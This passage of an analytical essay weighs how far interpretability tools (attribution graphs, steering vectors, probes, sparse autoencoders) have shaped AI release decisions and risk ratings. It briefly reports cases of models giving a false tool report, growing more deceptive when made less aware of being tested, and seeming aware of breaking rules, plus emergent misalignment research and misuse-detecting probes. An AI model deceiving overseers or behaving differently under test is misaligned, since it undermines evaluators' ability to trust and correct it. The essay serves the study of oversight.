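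Some outside readers doubt that any of the evidence determines the ratings very precisely. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the marginal risk judgements "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low. He had also agreed with the release of Opus 4.6 under level 3, but warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was breaking down. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the Risk Report's methods but accepted that the risk was low. If ratings depend this much on judgement, interpretability could be influencing them informally, through the impressions of the people who decide.

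The table puts each documented case at the furthest degree of effect that the public evidence supports:

| Model | Method | What it contributed | Furthest documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Attribution graph | The false tool report came from an earlier calculation | Explanation |
| Opus 4.6 | Attribution graph | A memorised wrong answer lay behind "48" | Explanation |
| Opus 4.6 | Activation oracle and features | The model guessed the user's native language early | Explanation |
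| Opus 4.6 | Features | Some training environments made the model suspect a test | Change in practice (monitoring) |
| Opus 4.6 | Steering vectors | Tests may understate cooperation with misuse | Explanation |
| Opus 4.7 | Steering vectors | Less test awareness brought more deception | Explanation, and the release went ahead |
| Mythos Preview | Several, in a 24-hour check | No coherent misaligned goals found | Change in practice (a new check) |
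| Mythos 5 | Unspecified analyses | The model seemed aware of breaking rules | Explanation |
| Mythos 5.2 | Unspecified research | One of four sources of evidence | Mention |

The two cases that used graphs produced only explanations. Two other uses led to a change in practice, but none of the four has been shown to have changed a release or a rating.

### No public record isn't the same as no effect

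These conclusions come from documents that Anthropic wrote about its own models, which could overstate or understate how much the findings affected decisions. A developer might act on a finding without reporting it. For example, after the graph traced "48" to the model's memory, someone may have corrected a batch of answer keys, and system cards rarely mention such routine fixes. Releases may also have been delayed by a few days while researchers investigated a strange result.

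The published record could also make attribution graphs look more useful than they are. Anthropic developed the method and chooses which investigations to publish, so cases where a graph was confusing or misleading are less likely to appear. As with Haiku, outsiders can't recompute the graph for the tool result to check whether it supports the benign explanation. Anthropic also didn't report how many graphs its researchers made for Opus 4.6 before getting the two it describes.

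Even a complete record would not settle whether a decision would have been different without the method. Anthropic treated its interpretability results as one reason among several for trusting its tests of Opus 4.6. When several kinds of evidence all support release, removing one usually doesn't change the decision. A case where the evidence disagreed would be a fairer test of the method, and Opus 4.7 is the closest to that so far.

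### Work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have also studied their models' internals for safety. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, used sparse autoencoders to investigate why a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers can become harmful in general. They found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly affected the behaviour, and they suggested that developers could watch for such features as an early warning. This research on deliberately mistrained models supports a possible form of monitoring, but it isn't a release decision.

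Google DeepMind has used probes, a simpler tool than attribution graphs, to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from a model's internal activity. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. They report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. By the four degrees used here, that's a change in practice, and arguably a more substantial one than anything on record for attribution graphs. The probes can block a request as it arrives, but they don't show why the model would have answered it.

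### Is the method worth the effort?

The success of probes was also part of the reason DeepMind's interpretability team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In March 2025, the month Anthropic published the Haiku graphs, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent in users' messages almost perfectly, even in types of message that weren't in the training data. Probes restricted to a small number of autoencoder features could learn the training examples but did less well on the new types.

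The result is only indirectly relevant to attribution graphs. A probe should do well at detecting harmful intent, because researchers have already named that concept and have examples of it. In the tool case, nobody had labelled examples of "the model is reporting its own earlier calculation", and a probe for deception might have made the case look worse than it was. But if transcoders also lose information about harmful intent, a graph of a refusal will be missing part of the reason for it. DeepMind continued some work in the area, releasing Gemma Scope 2 in December of that year.

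That same month, members of the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. They argued that researchers should choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest method first. Anthropic's steering work on evaluation awareness fits this approach well. It answered a question that mattered to the assessment, used random vectors as a control, and did not need a transcoder.

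Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more sweeping criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and may have no explanation that is both faithful and short enough for a person to understand. They point out that years of effort and investment have produced few practical results. They prefer to work from the top down, finding how a model represents a concept such as honesty and then monitoring or adjusting that representation, without first understanding the model's parts.

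Attribution graphs offer some support for this criticism, since no pruning setting made the acronym graph both small and nearly complete. The parts of Anthropic's assessments that came closest to influencing decisions also used steering vectors, which are top-down because each one represents a whole concept.

But the criticism is strongest against the goal of understanding an entire model, and Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs only as a source of hypotheses. Researchers may be able to explain a particular reply even if they can't understand the whole model. In the tool case, for example, the researchers had a narrow question about a single reply, and the graph suggested an answer that the feature labels had obscured.

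*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) similarly defends the underlying tools. It argues that the negative results mostly come from tasks in which researchers already know what they want to find or control, and that autoencoders are more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. If so, graphs and features would be most valuable early in an investigation, and simpler tools would take over once the problem has been identified. This value is hard to demonstrate. In the tool case, features for deception turned up without anyone having specified them, but an ordinary audit found the behaviour itself.

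Another reply is that the methods are young. Less than a year after publishing graphs of Haiku, Anthropic was using them on a much stronger model and had a way to explain attention. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a target for interpretability to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

Nothing the company has reported so far comes close to that standard. The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the model's most concerning behaviours, and incidents changed the risk rating before any internal finding did. The research was new in 2025, which fairly explains its short record then, but that explanation becomes less convincing with every release that depends on other evidence.
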